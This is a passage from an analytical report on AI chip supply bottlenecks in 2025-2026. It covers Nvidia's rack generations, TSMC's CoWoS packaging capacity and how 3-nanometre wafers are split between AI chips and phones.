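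Customers did lose the use of the GPUs during the delay. If 360,000 GPUs start running three months late, customers lose 90,000 GPU-years of computing. This was a real shortage for a company training a model in spring 2025, but the delay barely affects the total stock of accelerators over several years, because the late racks still arrive and keep working.

Nvidia's sales also kept rising. Its data centre revenue was 66% higher in autumn 2025 than a year earlier, and the worst GB200 problems all fell within that year. Revenue, for the same reason as inventory, doesn't show how many racks were working, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a long stoppage.

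### Vera Rubin arrived on time

The next full change of chips came in 2026. Rumours of design problems circulated again before the launch, and *NVIDIA Squashes Vera Rubin Rumors, First Shipments Rolling Out In July* (Mujtaba) compared them to those about Blackwell. Suppliers were again confident. In late June, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported that server suppliers expected the product transition to end that quarter and business to pick up in the next.

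They were right. Nvidia started making the components in spring and began production shipments of racks in August. On the call that month, it forecast that Vera Rubin would bring in about 20% of data centre revenue in the quarter ending 25 October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* converted this to about $20 billion by assuming that data centres would make up 92% of the company's forecast revenue of $108 billion. Shilov (2026) reported the result in November in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

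| | August forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $108 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data centre revenue | about $99.4 billion | $107.6 billion |
| of which Vera Rubin | about $19.9 billion | about $20 billion |
| of which everything else | about $79.5 billion | about $87.6 billion |

Vera Rubin met its forecast almost exactly, and the rest of the data centre business, mostly Blackwell, beat its forecast by about $8 billion. Vera Rubin added $20 billion, while the rest of the business shrank very little from about $89 billion the quarter before. Server makers evidently started building the new rack without cutting back much on the old one.

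Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia did not disclose how many racks it shipped or their average price, but the company's own figures allow an estimate. Nvidia puts Vera Rubin revenue at about $40 billion per gigawatt, so $20 billion in revenue corresponds to half a gigawatt. A rack draws 180 to 220 kilowatts, so half a gigawatt would run 2,300 to 2,800 racks if they used all the power. Cooling and other equipment use some of it, so 2,000 to 2,500 racks is more likely, or at most 180,000 GPUs. Some of the revenue may also come from boards not yet installed in racks.

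Even 2,500 racks over the roughly 12 weeks from the start of August is only about 210 a week, much less than Foxconn alone said it could build a year earlier. Not all of that capacity suits Vera Rubin, but total assembly capacity does not seem to have limited the launch quarter to $20 billion.

Customers also got racks running faster. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell, the family that includes the GB200. If that month runs from delivery to first use, then at a steady 385 racks a week, the faster installation cuts the number of delivered racks sitting idle at any moment from about 3,300 to about 1,700. Customers gain the use of some 1,600 racks once, without any factory building more. By late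 October, Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

During the transition, some of the largest cloud companies do seem to have held back orders until they could get the new rack. In the quarter before the launch, Nvidia's revenue from these companies grew by 13%, compared with 25% from its other data centre customers. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, expected growth at the large cloud companies to speed up again as more Vera Rubin systems became available.

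The shortage continued after a smooth launch. In August customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue could double in its next fiscal year, which ends in January 2028, but the company expected growth of only about 70% because of limited supply. It could therefore meet about 85% of the demand it saw (1.7 ÷ 2). By November it had raised its growth forecast to roughly 75%. An analyst asked Jensen Huang, then chief executive, to rank the constraints, from power and buildings to memory and wafers. Huang declined to rank them, saying that "our entire supply chain is challenged", and did not single out either racks or wafers as the main problem.

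### The dispute over Kyber

Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, changes much more than Vera Rubin did. It holds 144 GPUs instead of 72, mounts them in vertical trays, and connects them through a large circuit board called a midplane, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. Nvidia planned Kyber for Rubin Ultra, the GPU due in 2027.

On 5 July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia's Kyber rack was more than 12 months late and would come in 2028. It blamed the midplane, which it described as difficult to manufacture. Longport, a stock-trading platform that carried the news, quotes the firm as saying that Nvidia had also cancelled a fallback design, which would have joined two 72-GPU racks back to back. Customers had objected to that design, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026).

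Moving a rack's connections from cables into a midplane could turn a repair problem into a yield problem. An NVL72 uses thousands of separate copper cables instead of a midplane. If each of its 5,184 connections had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, all of them would work in 60% of racks (0.9999^5184), and workers could fix the other 40% by replacing bad cables. If a single board had twice as many connections with the same fault rate, all of them would work in only 35% of boards, and a fault buried between the layers usually means scrapping the whole board. Real boards have spare paths and repairable spots, which would reduce the number scrapped.

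Nvidia denied the delay. "Our roadmap is intact," a spokesperson said. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, reported the same denial a few days later. The statement doesn't rule out a Kyber delay, because Nvidia could ship Rubin Ultra in its existing rack in 2027, follow with Kyber in 2028, and still call the roadmap intact.

Later statements have the same ambiguity. Nobody mentioned Kyber on the August earnings call. In Nvidia's 17 November results, Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track". Kerravala lists that roadmap as Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028, but both names refer to chips rather than racks. SemiAnalysis made a specific claim with a date and a cause, and Nvidia has answered only in general terms. That makes a delay more likely than not, but Nvidia knows its own schedule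 better than any outside analyst, and a Kyber shipment in 2027 would prove SemiAnalysis wrong.

A rack delay does not necessarily reduce the number of accelerators. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reports that suppliers in Taiwan expected no change to Nvidia's chip plans or to server supply chains. If Rubin Ultra goes into the current rack, customers would lose the ability to link 144 GPUs at full speed, which would make each GPU less useful for very large models. The delay could even help supply, since server makers would spend another year building a rack they already know.

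### A temporary limit, with some exceptions

The four designs differ in how much of the rack Nvidia changed, and this matches the amount of trouble quite well.

| Rack | Main changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | New rack, cooling and cabling | Peak shipments slipped to mid-2025 |
| GB300 | New GPU; same rack and, reportedly, same board design | Server makers reported no major problems |
| Vera Rubin | New chips, trays and cooling; same basic rack | About $20 billion of sales in the first quarter |
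| Kyber | New rack, vertical trays and midplane | Reported delay to 2028, which Nvidia denies |

Nvidia's racks seem to face a start-up delay of some months each time the basic design changes, though four cases, one of them unresolved, can't prove this. Huang gave a similar explanation in August, when he said that the first 72-GPU rack had been very hard to build and had forced Nvidia to reinvent its supply chain. Vera Rubin is the third generation of that rack, and much of what engineers had already learned about making the couplings seal and the links work carried over.

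Shortages of materials, such as the circuit boards and optical parts that Broadcom is short of, may last longer because experience in assembling racks does not increase their supply. EconoTimes expects pressure on wafers and packaging to continue through 2027 and 2028, but it lists boards and optical parts only as current limits, which is little evidence of how long those shortages will last.

Rising demand per rack could prolong the shortage of circuit boards. A Vera Rubin rack uses 2.3 times as much high-grade board as a GB300 rack. If all production moves from the GB300 to Vera Rubin and the number of racks also rises by half, demand for high-grade board grows to nearly three and a half times its old level (2.3 × 1.5). Board makers press boards from laminates, which are sheets of resin and glass cloth covered with copper, so laminate makers and their cloth suppliers would have to grow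 much faster than rack makers. Kyber's midplane would add to the demand for difficult boards, so its delay might relieve these suppliers a little.

Optical parts mostly connect racks to each other, so a shortage doesn't stop Foxconn from finishing a rack, but it can leave a finished rack unable to join a large cluster. Nvidia and others want to replace today's plug-in optical modules with co-packaged optics, which put the parts that convert signals to light beside the switch chip. According to a summary on Coinlive, SemiAnalysis expects co-packaged optics to sell less than the market hopes in 2027 and thinks mass production may not start until 2028 or 2029. It cites low yields when attaching the optical parts, difficulty in combining them with the chip, and cost. If that forecast is right, data centres will keep buying plug-in modules for longer, which would add to demand for parts that Broadcom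 says are already in short supply.

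## How does advanced packaging work, and how short is it?

A packaging flaw helped delay the GB200, and CoWoS capacity had already been short for a year before that rack shipped. Packaging was once a cheap last step that gave a chip a case and pins. An accelerator needs much more from its packaging because it exchanges data with its memory over more wires than a circuit board can hold. Each stack of HBM4, the memory in Vera Rubin, has 2,048 data connections, so a GPU with eight stacks has over 16,000. CoWoS runs these connections through an interposer, a thin layer under the dies that contains wiring and usually no transistors.

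### From dies to a package

Chip-on-wafer-on-substrate is named for the order of its steps. In the original version, TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer and prints layers of copper wiring on it. The wiring is much coarser than a processor's, so TSMC can print it with older machines and use its EUV scanners for other work. TSMC also etches deep holes into the wafer and fills them with copper, which will later carry power and signals down through the interposer.

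Machines then place processor dies and HBM stacks face down on this wafer, one set for each future package. The tens of thousands of solder bumps on a die must line up with matching pads on the wafer. Heat melts the solder, and resin fills the gaps between the bumps.

Next, TSMC grinds the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes shows, adds larger bumps and saws the wafer into units. Each unit goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's circuit board. A metal lid goes on top.

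Manufacturers test the dies and the memory before packaging and the whole unit afterwards, which takes a lot of equipment. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, TSMC's C.C. Wei said testers had run short because some customers' products need more of them.

The first round of tests matters because one bad part can ruin everything attached to it. If each die or memory stack attaches successfully 99.5% of the time, a package with one processor die and six stacks works 97% of the time (0.995^7), but one with four dies and 16 stacks works only 90% of the time (0.995^20). The larger package also wastes more good silicon when it fails.

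### Why larger packages use so much capacity

Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a scanner can expose at once, 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. An interposer can cover several reticles, although a die normally has to fit within one. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions.

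Packaging capacity is measured in wafers per month, so the number of accelerators it can produce depends on how many interposers fit on a wafer. The figures below assume square interposers in a straight grid on a 300-millimetre wafer and ignore the wafer's unusable rim.

| Interposer | Area | Wafer area ÷ interposer area | Whole interposers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reticles | 1,716 mm² | 41 | 32 |
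| 5 reticles | 4,290 mm² | 16 | 12 |
| 9 reticles | 7,722 mm² | 9 | 5 |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 mm² | 6 | 2 |

If a company moves from two-reticle packages to five-reticle ones, each wafer holds 12 packages instead of 32. To ship 50% more accelerators, it then needs 1.5 × 32 ÷ 12 = 4 times as many packaging wafers. Packaging capacity can therefore quadruple while accelerator shipments less than double.

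A larger package usually holds more processor silicon too, so larger packages alone don't make packaging scarcer than logic wafers. Packaging demand grows faster when memory takes up more of the interposer or when more of the round wafer is wasted at its edge. The edge loss is moderate at five reticles, where the 12 interposers that fit cover 73% of the wafer, but at nine reticles the interposers that fit cover only 55%.

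To reduce this waste, TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A panel 300 millimetres square has only 27% more area than the wafer, but it would hold nine interposers of the nine-reticle size, while the wafer holds five. Wei said in July that a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, probably CoPoS, needed about another year to mature.

### How packaging became the limit

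When orders for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs jumped in 2023, TSMC had the fabs to make the dies but too few lines to package them. In September of that year, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage was in CoWoS packaging capacity, not AI chips. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and Liu expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half.

Capacity and shipment estimates support Liu's diagnosis. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023 as 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month. With 32 packages per wafer and one large die in each, roughly Hopper's layout, the midpoint is enough to package about 460,000 dies a month. At 42 good dies per logic wafer (60 dies, of which 70% pass), making those dies takes about 11,000 logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 347,000 wafers of its 5-nanometre family, which includes Hopper's process, in the first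 quarter of 2024, or about 116,000 a month. All the CoWoS lines could therefore use only about a tenth of those wafers, so another logic fab would not have increased the supply of accelerators.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the figures that Epoch AI collects come from industry analysts:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
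| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 43% |

TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports a plan for 2027 to expand CoWoS capacity by over 60%, but doesn't give the starting point. Growth of 60% from the end of 2025 would reach only about 112,000 wafers a month, hardly more than the estimate for the end of 2026. The plan more likely starts from the end of 2026, which would mean about 160,000 by the end of 2027.

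Even an increase from 100,000 to 160,000 wafers a month could yield fewer packages. If every product went from a five-reticle interposer to a nine-reticle one, the number of interposers would fall by a third (1.6 × 5 ÷ 12 = 0.67). Each package would contain more compute, and the whole industry won't switch in one year, but wafers per month are a poor guide to the number of accelerators.

### The Blackwell flaw

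Hopper's interposer is one piece of silicon. Large pieces are brittle and expensive, so Nvidia adopted a variant called CoWoS-L for Blackwell. It uses small silicon bridges, embedded in resin, only where dies need dense links. Wiring in an organic material carries the other connections.

The silicon and organic materials in a package expand by different amounts when they get hot. Silicon grows by about 3 parts per million for each degree, and a typical organic material by about 15. If a package warms by 200 degrees during soldering, an organic layer would expand by 12 × 200 = 2,400 parts per million more than a silicon one. At a point 30 millimetres from the centre, the difference is 0.07 millimetres, which is more than the usual spacing between the finest bumps. The layers can't slide freely, so the assembly bends, which can crack joints or pull them apart.

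Industry reports in 2024 attributed Blackwell's poor packaging yield to this kind of mismatch. In October of that year, Huang said the chip worked but had a low yield because of a design flaw that was entirely Nvidia's fault. Nvidia fixed the flaw by changing a photomask for the GPU, reportedly to alter the top metal layers and the bumps. Fabs add those layers last, so they can apply the change to wafers already far along in production. That is probably why the fix took months and not another full production cycle.

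While the flaw lasted, it wasted dies and memory as well as packaging capacity. At a hypothetical yield of 60%, each finished accelerator would use 1.67 sets of dies and memory, compared with 1.05 sets at 95%. Nvidia would have needed nearly 60% more of both for the same output, which to a buyer would have looked much like a wafer shortage.

The flaw doesn't seem to have recurred as packages have grown. Wei said in October 2026 that yields on the five-reticle packages were very good.

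### Is packaging still short?

The shortage lasted longer than the year and a half Liu had predicted, which ended in spring 2025. In October 2025, the supply of both wafers and advanced packaging was still very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's earnings call.

Accounts from 2026 disagree about whether the shortage of advanced packaging is easing. In March, Chiam and colleagues called CoWoS "tight but easing" and said wafer fabrication was the main bottleneck. At the end of April, TrendForce still saw a severe shortage of this kind of packaging and expected it to ease only slightly by 2027. On 7 July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia and other chip designers were still short of supply because TSMC's advanced wafers and CoWoS were both tight.

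Nine days later, an analyst asked Wei about Intel's rival packaging method. "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth," Wei replied. He welcomed the competition because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. His answer is the best evidence against the view that only wafers limit output. Intel's lines could raise TSMC's wafer sales only if TSMC could make more wafers than existing lines can package.

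Wei had some reason to say this, since being full is the most comfortable explanation for losing packaging orders to Intel. But he didn't need to tell investors that TSMC was holding its customers back, and he knows the state of its packaging lines better than any outside analyst. In the same call, he described the gap between demand and supply at 3 nanometres and below as "very big".

In October, Wei discussed the size and yield of the new packages and said that TSMC would build 13 plants for advanced wafers and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years. Neither point establishes how short packaging was by then. On 28 October, *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網, reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, and that packaging orders were taking longer because equipment was arriving late. This is weaker evidence than a price rise announced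 by TSMC, but it doesn't fit with a shortage that had been easing since March.

### Does TSMC match its packaging to its wafers?

If TSMC sizes its packaging capacity to match its N3 wafer supply, as Chiam and colleagues argue, its packaging lines can be full even when only wafers limit output. Packaging capacity was once small compared with wafer supply, but the gap has certainly narrowed. At the end of 2026, CoWoS lines running 100,000 wafers a month, with 12 packages per wafer and two large dies in each package, would need about 57,000 logic wafers a month. That is over two-fifths of the N3 wafers TSMC was making at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Two years earlier, packaging could use only a tenth of 5-nanometre output. N3 also has to supply phones, CPUs and network chips, and some accelerators still use the older process, so we can't tell from this calculation which capacity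 is smaller.

A careful planner would build more packaging capacity than it expected to need, which is a problem for the argument. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion. Advanced wafer processes take 70–80% of it, while packaging, testing, masks and some other items share 10–20%. Spending a tenth more on that second group would cost $0.6–1.3 billion. TSMC's most expensive wafers can't become accelerators without packaging, so some spare capacity would be a low-cost way to avoid leaving them unfinished. If TSMC planned enough packaging for its wafers and still ran short, either its forecast was wrong or it couldn't get the equipment in time.

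The forecast could quite plausibly have been wrong. *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) describes how TSMC found extra N3 wafers during 2026 by converting 5-nanometre tools and getting more out of its existing lines. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20% in the second quarter and 22% in the third, or 46% in total. If CoWoS capacity grew steadily between the year-end estimates, it rose by only about 20% over the same period. Some of the revenue growth came from higher prices and from CPUs that don't need CoWoS, but the gap between the two growth rates is large enough to explain how the packaging shortage could be easing in March and holding customers back in July.

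Data on how many unfinished chips have entered packaging could settle whether packaging is short. If testing and cutting take two and a half weeks, and packaging and final tests take the usual eight, then 76% of the dies that have left the fab but aren't yet in finished accelerators should have entered packaging (8 ÷ 10.5). If dies also had to wait eight weeks for a free packaging line, the share would fall to 43% (8 ÷ 18.5). Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of work in process in January 2026 but doesn't disclose how much of it had reached packaging. Epoch AI assumes 70%, based on the normal times, so its figure can't show whether there is a queue.

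It would also help to see what happens if phone makers give up N3 wafers. If accelerator output soon rises by the same amount, packaging had room to spare and Chiam and colleagues are right, but they are wrong if the extra dies wait in storage. New packaging lines at Intel or Amkor would test the opposite case, because they should raise the total number of accelerators only if TSMC's own packaging lines are limiting output.

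The bottleneck may also differ between customers. TrendForce reports that Nvidia secured wafers, CoWoS capacity and key materials early, while Google secured some critical components late and grew less as a result. One company can have plenty of packaging but too few wafers, while its competitor has the reverse problem. Trading allocations would help both, but competitors have little reason to do it.

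### Ways round TSMC's lines

Specialist packaging companies can run the CoWoS process or a similar one. The largest are ASE, which owns SPIL, and Amkor. TrendForce says SPIL and Amkor have gained orders that TSMC couldn't take. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 GPUs for China when the United States seemed likely to grant export licences.

Packaging Nvidia's whole stock of 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025 would have taken 23,000 wafers, assuming 32 per wafer and a 95% yield. That is about ten days of TSMC's packaging capacity at the time. An order this size would be large for a newcomer but would add little to the total. Firm volumes for the outside companies are hard to find, so their contribution is easy to exaggerate.

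三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026) reported on 9 October that TSMC had found another partner for CoWoS, apparently the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries.

Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) differs more from CoWoS because it has no interposer. Intel embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges where two dies meet, and the dies sit directly on top. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to help deliver power. Without an interposer wafer, EMIB avoids the edge loss that limits very large CoWoS packages. SPIL has its own bridge method, called FOEB.

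Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are adopting EMIB to different degrees, while TSMC continues to make their dies. This lets both companies use wafers that TSMC has no capacity to package. They can't switch quickly, because the bumps on a die have to be positioned to suit the package, and TrendForce notes that designers finalise most chips one to three years ahead. There also seems to be some doubt that the alternatives will arrive on time. When an analyst asked in October whether TSMC would step in if a competitor failed to deliver, Wei answered only that getting customers' products to market was TSMC's first priority.

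New fabs abroad don't yet reduce the load on Taiwan's packaging lines. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported in July that every Blackwell die made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's latest $100 billion commitment to Arizona includes packaging plants, but Wei gave no schedule for them.

### Substrates and glass cloth

All of these methods end with a substrate, and substrates are also in short supply. Manufacturers build them from layers of copper and insulating film around a stiff core reinforced with glass cloth. Large packages need cloth made of T-glass, which expands very little when heated and so keeps the substrate flat. The cloth for the high-speed boards in a rack has to preserve electrical signals, so suppliers can't simply use one in place of the other.

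TrendForce found in April that the CoWoS shortage had spread to substrates, packaging materials and packaging equipment. Nvidia had bought T-glass and substrates ahead of its competitors. TrendForce gives no quantities, so it is unclear how many accelerators those competitors lost as a result.

Larger packages add to this demand, as they do to demand for CoWoS wafers. A substrate has to be bigger than the dies it carries, and a wider one usually needs more layers and warps more easily, so fewer pass inspection. EMIB may increase the pressure on supply because it puts the fine connections in the substrate, while CoWoS puts them in the interposer. A company that switches from CoWoS to Intel's EMIB no longer has to wait for TSMC's packaging lines, but it needs a substrate that is harder to make, from an industry already short of materials.

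## Why are there too few 3-nanometre wafers for AI chips?

In early 2024 TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines could use only about a tenth of its 5-nanometre wafers, so logic wafers were not limiting the supply of AI chips. By 2026 they were scarce too, because demand for AI had grown enormously and nearly every designer of AI chips had moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, at about the same time, while phone and PC makers were still using it.

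### Why the demand converged

A newer process fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power per calculation, so designers move to it once the yield and price are acceptable. Designers were slow to adopt N3 because, according to Chiam and colleagues, the first version had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. Its successor, N3E, needs far fewer EUV layers and was cheaper, and more customers adopted it. Until 2026 most of the demand came from phones and PCs.

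| Chips made on N3 | Use | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek processors | Phones | From 2023 |
| Apple M3 to M5, Intel Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake | PCs | From 2023 |
| AMD MI350X | Accelerator | Before 2026 |
| Google TPU v7 | Accelerator | In production during 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Accelerator | First wafers in early 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Accelerator | 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera | CPU in Rubin racks | 2026 |
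| NVLink 6, Spectrum 6, Tomahawk 6 | Network switches | Current generation |

According to TrendForce, AI chips moved from 4 to 3 nanometres between late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved to 2 nanometres, so both groups were using 3-nanometre wafers at the same time.

Accelerators are only part of the AI demand for N3 wafers. The 36 CPUs and 36 switch chips in a Vera Rubin rack also use N3, and the rack's faster network needs optical modules with 3-nanometre signal processors. TSMC also makes some HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of memory stacks, on N3. In July 2026 C.C. Wei said that AI agents were reviving demand for CPUs, and that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. Without that balance, some GPUs would have no CPU to run them.

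### How much of N3 goes to AI

Using SemiAnalysis's models of accelerator shipments and chip factory capacity, Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. They count host CPUs and network chips as AI, so the share for accelerators alone would be lower.

TSMC doesn't publish its N3 capacity or how it divides the wafers, so outsiders can't check these shares directly. The forecasts also depend on customers' plans, which tend to be optimistic. Wei said in July that he believed every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three chip designers each expect to win half the market, their honest forecasts add up to 150% of it.

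The capacity figures come from the Asian press. 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, cites Taiwan's United Daily News on the plans TSMC shared with its suppliers in September. The second-quarter estimate appears in both TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) and Sohail's *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (2026). Sohail took it from the Commercial Times, and TechNode published the same range a day later, so the two reports probably share one source.

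| Date | N3 wafers per month | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | 정 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | TechNode, Sohail |
| End of 2026 (planned) | 180,000 | 정 |
| Mid-2027 (planned) | 210,000 | 정 |

We can roughly estimate where the wafers go by combining these figures with SemiAnalysis's shares. We assume that capacity averages 160,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027, and that TSMC uses all of it.

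| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers in the year | 1.9 million | 2.4 million |
| AI's share | just under 60% | 86% |
| Wafers for AI | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Wafers for everyone else | 0.8 million | 0.3 million |

AI companies would get over 80% more N3 wafers, while total N3 capacity would grow only 25%. About half of the increase would come from new capacity and half from wafers that phone and PC makers had used the year before. Phone and PC makers could not give up that many again in 2028, because they would have only about 300,000 left. From then on, the supply of N3 wafers for AI could grow barely faster than total N3 capacity.

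### What phone makers could give up

Chiam and colleagues estimated that phones would account for 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculated how many of these a weak phone market would free up. Phone makers had placed orders expecting sales to grow slightly that year, but expensive memory was raising phone prices, and there were already signs of a fall in sales of more than 10%.

| Phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra TPU v7s |
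|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The larger shift would fill about 9,700 racks of 72 GPUs each, which together would draw roughly two gigawatts. Phone makers would lose about 55 million processors, assuming each processor measures 100 square millimetres and a wafer yields about 500 good ones.

The 700,000 GPUs would also need 5.6 million HBM stacks, at eight per GPU. At 12 packages per CoWoS wafer, they would need about 58,000 packaging wafers, or around 6% of TSMC's estimated packaging capacity for 2026. TSMC can't turn a half-finished phone wafer into GPUs, so it could reallocate only wafers it hasn't started, and those take nearly half a year to become accelerators.

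The estimate implies 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer (700,000 ÷ 109,000), which is surprisingly few. A wafer with 42 good large dies, the number assumed earlier for Hopper, would supply 21 GPUs of two dies each. Each GPU also needs half a CPU and half a switch chip. If those chips are as big as a GPU die, the wafer is enough for 14 GPUs (42 ÷ 3). The figure would fall to 6.4 only if the yield were about 32% or the rest of the system used much more N3 silicon per GPU. Chiam and colleagues may have been cautious about a chip that had barely entered production.

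This uncertainty affects the comparison with packaging. If every package held a Rubin GPU, the CoWoS lines expected at the end of 2026 would need the 57,000 logic wafers a month calculated earlier at 21 GPUs per wafer, but nearly 190,000 at 6.4. The higher figure exceeds TSMC's entire planned N3 capacity, so wafers would then clearly be the tighter limit. In practice, many packages hold TPUs, of which a wafer yields about 14 on SemiAnalysis's figures, or Blackwell dies, which don't use N3.

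Some wafers seem to have moved from phones to AI. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 30% in the second, while total revenue grew by 12%. If wafers made up a constant share of total revenue, N3 revenue grew by about a third. Smartphone revenue fell by 4% over the same period. But phone orders are often weak in spring, and TSMC was also expanding N3, so not all of the growth came from wafers diverted from phones.

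Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a kingmaker that clearly favours AI customers over consumer electronics. Wei denied this in April, saying "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites". The revenue figures are compatible with both accounts. Phone makers could be leaving N3 by choice, either because they are selling fewer phones or because their next processors use N2.

### Why TSMC was unprepared

TSMC's capital spending fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in each of the next two years, and didn't pass its 2022 level until 2025. New capacity takes two to three years to build, so the shortage in 2026 is largely the result of TSMC starting too few fabs in 2023 and 2024.

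This caution was defensible at the time. N3 had started badly, its main customers were in a mature phone market, and packaging limited the supply of accelerators more than wafers did. TSMC also bears most of the cost of an empty fab, while a shortage mainly hurts its customers. And TSMC had long avoided adding capacity to a process once it reached its planned size, a practice it abandoned for N3 in April 2026.

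By July TSMC had raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion. It plans to spend $42–51 billion of that on advanced processes, more than it spent on everything in 2022. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, declined to give a three-year figure but said TSMC would spend far more over the next three years than it had over the past three.

### Why money doesn't produce wafers at once

TSMC needs cleanroom space for new machines. A cleanroom is a production hall with constantly filtered air and a floor that damps vibration, because a speck of dust or a slight tremor can ruin a chip. Once the building is finished, workers install the machines and connect them to power, gases, chemicals and ultrapure water. Engineers then adjust each machine until its results match those of the fabs already running the process.

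Engineers at a new fab also have to raise the yield. If a wafer takes about 14 weeks to make, they can see fewer than four complete rounds of results a year, although measurements during production warn them of problems earlier. Raising the yield is easier for N3 because TSMC already knows how to run the process, so a new fab only has to reproduce good results.

New fabs take years to reach full production. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, and it was still ramping up production six years later, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second Arizona fab, which will run N3, should go faster. Construction was complete by April 2026, and the first machines were due in the fourth quarter. Volume production is due in the second half of 2027, more than a year after the building was finished, and turning the wafers into accelerators will take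 several more months.

Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC added another N3 fab to its plans in October.

| New N3 fab | Volume production due |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second fab) | Second half of 2027 |
| Japan (second fab) | 2028 |
| Tainan, further fab | First half of 2028 |

Land is another reason the expansion is spread over three countries. TSMC reserves its sites in Taiwan mainly for its newest process, now N2, which has to be near its research engineers.

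The longer programme is much larger but has few dates. On 4 December 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which could bring the total there to $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). The company broke ground on its fifth fab in the state the same day. If that fab takes two to three years, it will produce nothing before the end of 2028. When TSMC promised the previous $100 billion in July, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market and customer demand.

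### Getting more from existing fabs

If the reported capacity figures are right, TSMC's N3 capacity grew by over a third between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, without a new N3 fab. TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre tools to N3, which adds N3 capacity without requiring more cleanroom space, so this growth is compatible with the claim that TSMC has no spare cleanroom space. The lack of space limits total advanced wafer capacity more strictly than it limits N3 capacity.

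TSMC also does some of the work on N3 wafers in its 5- and 7-nanometre fabs. If another fab takes over ten of a wafer's 70 or so rounds, the N3 fab has 60 left and can handle up to 70 ÷ 60 = 1.17 times as many wafers. The gain is that large only if the ten rounds use the machines that limit the N3 fab's output. If those machines are EUV scanners, moving rounds that don't use EUV doesn't increase output.

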